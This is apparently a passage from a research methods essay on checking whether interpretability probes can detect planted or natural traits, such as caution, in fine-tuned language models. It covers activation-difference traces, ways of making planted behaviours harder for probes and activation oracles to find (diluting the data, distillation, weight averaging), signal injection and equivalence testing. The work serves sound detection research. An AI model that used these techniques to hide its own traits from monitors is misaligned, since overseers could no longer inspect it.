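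The main objection to planted traits is that they may be unusually easy to detect. People usually plant a trait by training on a few thousand examples of one thing, whereas a natural tendency emerges from a huge and varied body of data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models with planted facts, habits or preferences. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, though the web texts were unrelated to cooking.

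An AI investigator that had these differences and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. An investigator without them did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which is much broader, left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its errors by representing baking all the time. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a different tool, based on the models' predicted words, that also succeeds on such models. It found "kitten" and "furry" in a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

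A constant trace like this could let a probe separate trained variants from untrained ones on any prompt without detecting the trait. Using comparison variants trained on the same topics partly solves this, because they should have much of the same trace.

Diluting the training data also helps, but less dependably than early results suggested. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject, but some models, especially a small Llama, learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, then compared models that showed their planted behaviour about equally often, using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's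 activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

Two other methods worked better for Szablewski and colleagues. One worked the behaviour into the developer's original preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response over another. The other was distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a model that already has the behaviour. The oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on distilled models and 41.1% on directly trained ones. The researchers did not vary the strength of a behaviour within each family of models, so their results don't give a detection limit either.

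Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data, because it made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons. They recommend preference training followed by averaging back towards the base model. They also found that poorly done training can hide a behaviour. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

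Even with these doubts, a probe's failure to detect a planted trait is informative. Narrow training probably makes planted caution conspicuous, so a probe that misses it is unlikely to find natural caution of the same strength. A success is weaker evidence, because the detection limit measured on planted caution may be too low for natural caution.

### Injecting a signal of known size

Planting a trait lets a researcher set its strength in behaviour, whereas injecting a signal lets them set its strength in the activations. To inject a signal, the researcher takes the activations already collected, randomly assigns them to two equal classes, and adds αv to every vector in the "high" class, where v is a unit vector and α is the size of the signal. The researcher then reruns the whole pipeline many times for each α and plots how often it detects the signal.

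*RAPTOR* (2026), a paper on linear probes, gives the reason this is easy to calibrate: adding a direction shifts a linear probe's score in proportion to α. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares one score from each class, and the difference between two independent scores has √2 times the spread of a single score. Separations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give AUROCs of about 0.56, 0.64 and 0.76.

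Those figures assume that the probe already has the right weights. Learning the weights can cost most of the signal, which is why the researcher has to rerun the training instead of relying on the formula. Take 400 texts and 4,096 activations with equal, independent noise, and a simple probe whose weights are the difference between the two class averages. If it trains on 360 of the texts, the separation it achieves on new ones is roughly

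d² / √(d² + 4 × 4,096/360)

For d = 1 this is 0.15, so the AUROC is 0.54, well within the range expected from chance, instead of 0.76. Real activations are correlated and vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss depends on the signal's direction. The researcher should try several directions, including a persona vector for the trait.

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) planted weak signals in data from two image-recognition models and ran each analysis 20 times. One common comparison looked sound because it gave no false alarms, but it never detected a planted signal of 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits) and detected a signal twice as large at most once. A better test detected the weaker signal in 10 runs on one model and 11 on the other, with one false alarm in total.

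The detection limit matters even when a control passes. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tested whether 15 measurements of a partly trained network could identify another network that would react similarly to a change in its training. Using the measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. Truong then injected a known signal, and the analysis detected it only when it was well above the strength measured in the real data. Truong considers insensitivity an unlikely explanation for the null result, but an analysis with that detection limit could easily have missed a weak signal.

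Such limits are best found before data is collected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports six simulations that checked the planned measurements, run with no effect and with a planted one. Three of them led to a design being rejected.

Injecting a signal measures a pipeline's sensitivity only to signals of that form. Adding v moves every "high" example the same way, which is the pattern a linear probe is designed to detect. A pipeline could detect an injected signal of d = 0.5 every time and still miss the exclusive-or pattern, or a disposition that the prompts never activated. Injection also cannot reveal a poor choice of prompts, token or trait labels, because the researcher adds the signal after collecting the activations. A planted trait tests the prompts and the token as well, since the model has to produce the signal itself.

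### Excluding effects above a stated size

The null hypothesis in an ordinary significance test is that there is no effect. In an equivalence test, like the one Ferrara used for self-reports, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and a small study will usually fail to reject it.

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely within the margins. For a trait probe only the upper end matters, because accuracy below 50% is no sign of a readable trait. With accuracy p on n independent cases, the upper limit is approximately

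p + 1.645√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the probe's measured accuracy is 51% and the researcher wants to exclude an accuracy of 55%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit is 53.6%, so the study can exclude 55%. With 289 cases, the size of the Tartu sample, the upper limit is 55.8%, so it cannot. About 420 cases would be just enough at that measured accuracy. But measured accuracy varies by chance, so a researcher who expects a true accuracy of 50% needs about 620 cases for an 80% chance of excluding 55%.

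The researcher has to choose the equivalence margin before seeing the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the smallest margin that the data would support for each of its null results. It uses these margins only to state which effects the data exclude, and does not claim equivalence. One replication could exclude only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, and the paper counts that result as inconclusive.

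The cases must also be independent. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether linear and neural-network probes were equivalent in ten models. It averaged the repeated runs for each model and analysed the ten averages, using a fixed equivalence margin of 0.03. When a trait varies between models, each model likewise counts as one case.

### A reporting plan for one null result

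Suppose a researcher has 200 variants of one base model, fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, and a linear probe tries to identify the more cautious half. Training this many additional variants for a control is realistic, since Zhong and colleagues trained 720. The probe classifies 102 of the 200 held-out variants correctly, or 51%. A full report would include:

1. The claim and the margin, fixed in advance. Here the researcher aims to exclude an accuracy of 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the true accuracy is 50%, 200 variants give about an 88% chance of doing so.
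2. Evidence about the labels. Raters judge each variant's caution on two separate sets of prompts, and the researcher reports how far the variants differ and how well the two sets of ratings agree.
3. The basic controls. Half of the variants, chosen at random, get their prompts in French. The researcher also shuffles the caution labels across whole variants.
4. Planted caution. The researcher trains 100 cautious variants and 100 comparison variants by preference training or distillation, and averages their weights back towards the base model to get several strengths. The same raters judge them. The report gives the weakest difference in caution that the frozen pipeline detects.
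5. Injected signals. The researcher adds a direction to the activations of a random half of the original variants and plots detection against size.
6. The result and its upper limit, which is 56.8% in this example.

The table lists the conclusion each outcome would allow. "Natural strength" means the difference in rated caution between the two halves of the original 200 variants.

| Outcome | Conclusion |
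|---|---|
| The French control fails | None about caution, until the researcher has found the fault |
| The basic controls pass, but the two sets of ratings disagree | The probe did not predict these ratings, which may not measure caution |
| The pipeline misses all but very large injected signals | The study can exclude only a strong linear signal |
| The pipeline detects small injected signals but misses planted caution of natural strength | The null is uninformative, because caution may leave a weaker trace, a non-linear one or one in another place |
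| The pipeline detects planted caution of natural strength, but the upper limit is 60% or more | Inconclusive, and the study needs more variants |
| The pipeline detects planted caution of natural strength, the ratings agree, and the upper limit is below 60% | In variants like these, a linear probe of this kind does not reach 60% accuracy at the layers and token tested |
| The trait probe itself beats chance, and the shuffled labels do not | The result is not null, and the researcher has to check whether the probe detects caution or something that accompanies it |

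The example's upper limit of 56.8% supports the claim about 60% accuracy if the controls pass and the ratings agree. Planted caution may be easier to find than natural caution, so the researcher should plant it using more than one training method and report the worst detection limit.
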